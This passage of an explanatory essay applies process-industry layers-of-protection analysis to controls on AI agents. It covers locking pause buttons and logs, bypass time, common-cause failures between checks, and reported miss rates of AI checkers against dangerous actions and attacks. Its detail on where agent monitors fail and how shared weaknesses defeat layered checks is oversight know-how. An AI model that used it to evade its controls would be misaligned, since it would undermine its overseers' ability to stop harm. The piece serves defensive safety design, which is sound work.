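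A designer can decide to lock some controls, such as the agent's pause button and its log, with hardly any calculation. Almost no emergency requires a clerk to disconnect the button or erase the log. Neither gets in the way of harmless work, except when someone presses the button. Locking them has very little downside, so even a small chance that disabling them would cause harm justifies it.

### People adapt

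In the model, people's behaviour is fixed, although a lock may change it. If 15% of the work moves to an unmonitored tool after the company locks the control, the loss before emergencies rises from 200 to 320. If 25% moves, locking no longer has any advantage.

People may also become less careful. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a report by a British group of regulators and industry representatives, warned that someone who knows a colleague will check their work may take less care over it. In the example, a lock would lose its advantage if it encouraged people to give the agent riskier tasks and dangerous actions tripled as a result. That is a large increase, but it is more plausible if staff believe the control catches everything.

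A control can also lead people to use an agent more. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, but if the control caused the difference, the model omits both the value of the extra work and the extra opportunities for harm.

Finally, because the model adds up averages, it treats ten losses of 100 units the same as one loss of 1,000, although a company might survive the ten smaller losses and go bankrupt from the large one. Process engineers deal with rare disasters by setting a maximum acceptable frequency for each one, then working out how much protection is needed to stay below it.

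### Counting layers of protection

In layers of protection analysis, an engineer estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. If the result is above the acceptable frequency, the plant needs better protection.

| Protection | Typical probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| A person responding to an alarm | 0.1 |
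| The same, with exceptional care in design, training and review | 0.01 at best |
| Automatic safety function, level 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Automatic safety function, level 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 |

The figures for people come from HSE, and the levels come from international standards for automatic safety systems. An automatic system that doesn't meet those standards is credited with no more risk reduction than an ordinary alarm. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm with a human response can reduce risk by a factor of up to ten, and anyone claiming more must meet the stricter standard.

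In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept the figure of 0.1 for people without further calculation only if the person has at least 15 minutes to respond, has explicit instructions, can act alone and can see whether the action worked. They also want the site to keep records from drills. They think people are valuable in this role because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. In the locking model, that would reduce the harm from both needless blocks and emergencies.

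Clicking through permission requests is a very different task from answering a rare, clear alarm. Engineers use a failure probability of 0.1 for responses to alarms, but for the testers in Anthropic's experiment it was about 0.86. A company that assumed 0.1 for its developers would greatly overestimate its protection.

### One calculation

A worker who fills a fuel tank once a week, with a 1% chance each time of making an error that would overfill it, would make an average of 0.52 such errors a year (52 × 0.01). This example comes from the fuel storage report. The rest of the numbers are invented for illustration.

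1. A second worker responds to a high-level alarm and fails one time in ten. Overflows would then happen 0.052 times a year, or about once in 19 years.
2. The company will accept one overflow in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. It therefore needs another layer that fails no more than about once in 52 demands (0.001 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.019).
3. It installs an automatic shut-off that fails once in 100 demands. The expected frequency falls to 0.00052 a year, about once in 1,900 years, which meets the target.

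Now suppose workers can disable the shut-off and leave it disabled 5% of the time. It then fails to act on about 6% of demands (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), and the company can expect an overflow about once in 320 years. To meet the target, the company must keep the shut-off disabled for less than about 1% of the time, or roughly three days a year. It could use that figure as an annual limit on authorised bypasses.

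Time spent switched off increases failures proportionally more for a good control than for a poor one. If this shut-off is off 5% of the time, it fails about six times as often. A checker that already misses 11% of dangerous actions would miss about 15% with the same time off. As AI controls improve, their off switches will therefore account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

### When two layers count as one

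The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires each layer to be effective, independent and testable. An alarm isn't a complete layer if nobody has the means to act on it. A written procedure isn't one either, because it cannot detect or stop a hazard. If a worker's mistake starts the incident, a simple analysis doesn't count the same worker's response to the alarm as protection, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue, may still be present.

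These rules are easy to get wrong. Regulators reviewed a sample of safety assessments completed after Buncefield and found fundamental errors in how sites had counted independent layers, according to a document from UKOPA (2025), the association of British onshore pipeline operators.

Even a small shared weakness can outweigh everything else. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, separates the chance that one cause defeats both layers from the chance that each fails by itself. If the shared chance is s and the separate chances are p and q, the combined probability of failure is:

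s + (1 − s) × p × q

The alarm and shut-off in the tank example would both fail once in 1,000 demands if they were independent (0.1 × 0.01). If a shared cause such as a power cut also has a 1 in 200 chance of disabling both, they would both fail about six times in 1,000 demands. For an AI agent, the shared cause might be one administrator's password that unlocks both controls.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether checks on AI agents fail independently, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They would have missed about 1.1% in common if they failed independently, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges missed only 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. The rules match patterns in a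 command's text instead of using a model's judgement, which may explain why they missed different actions.

A designer choosing a second check should therefore ask what it catches that the first one misses. Yang added rules that reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Five of Yang's conclusions also reversed depending on whether a request for human review counted as a catch, so a company that relies on such requests needs somebody available to answer them.

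### Is there enough failure data for AI?

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because many similar valves have worn out in similar conditions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods built around such random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI, because software failures come from the design. A checker that handles one kind of request wrongly may make the same mistake for every customer, and a second copy would add little protection.

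AI systems can also fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) still consider estimating probabilities worthwhile, but recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, where past data are scarce. In a presentation on layers of protection analysis, Chambers (2016) of HSE warned that the method does not suit complex systems well, because many of their failures depend on one another.

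It is hard to choose a single miss rate from the available test results. Versions of Anthropic's checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the 52 real cases. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, also attacked the checker, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. The checker's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic cautions that this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Yang's rules did much worse on a collection they had not been designed for, missing 52.9% of the dangerous actions. None of Yang's tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks.

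For now, a designer could reasonably assume that an AI checker has a failure probability of about 0.1 on familiar work and a much higher one elsewhere. That figure is also the limit engineers place on automatic protection that doesn't meet their standards. But a failure probability that is acceptable for a rare alarm may be too high for an agent. HSE uses the probability of failure on demand for systems that have to act no more than once a year. If an agent attempts one dangerous action a day, a checker that misses a tenth of them lets through about 36 a year.

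Rough estimates are still enough for some decisions. In the locking example, if the catch rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, the break-even cost of emergencies is between 100 and about 213 units. A company that is confident its emergencies cost less than 100 units can lock the control without knowing the catch rate more precisely.

The frequency of dangerous actions matters more. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, instead of ten, the control costs more than it saves, whether locked or optional. If 100 are dangerous, the break-even cost rises to 2,225. Checking a random sample of the log is a slow way to measure this frequency, because at the rate in the example, 1,000 actions would contain about one dangerous one. A company can learn faster by also recording near misses, including actions that staff refused. It can plant test actions to measure how many the control catches, and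 it can get most of the remaining numbers by recording when people switch the control off or ask for a bypass.
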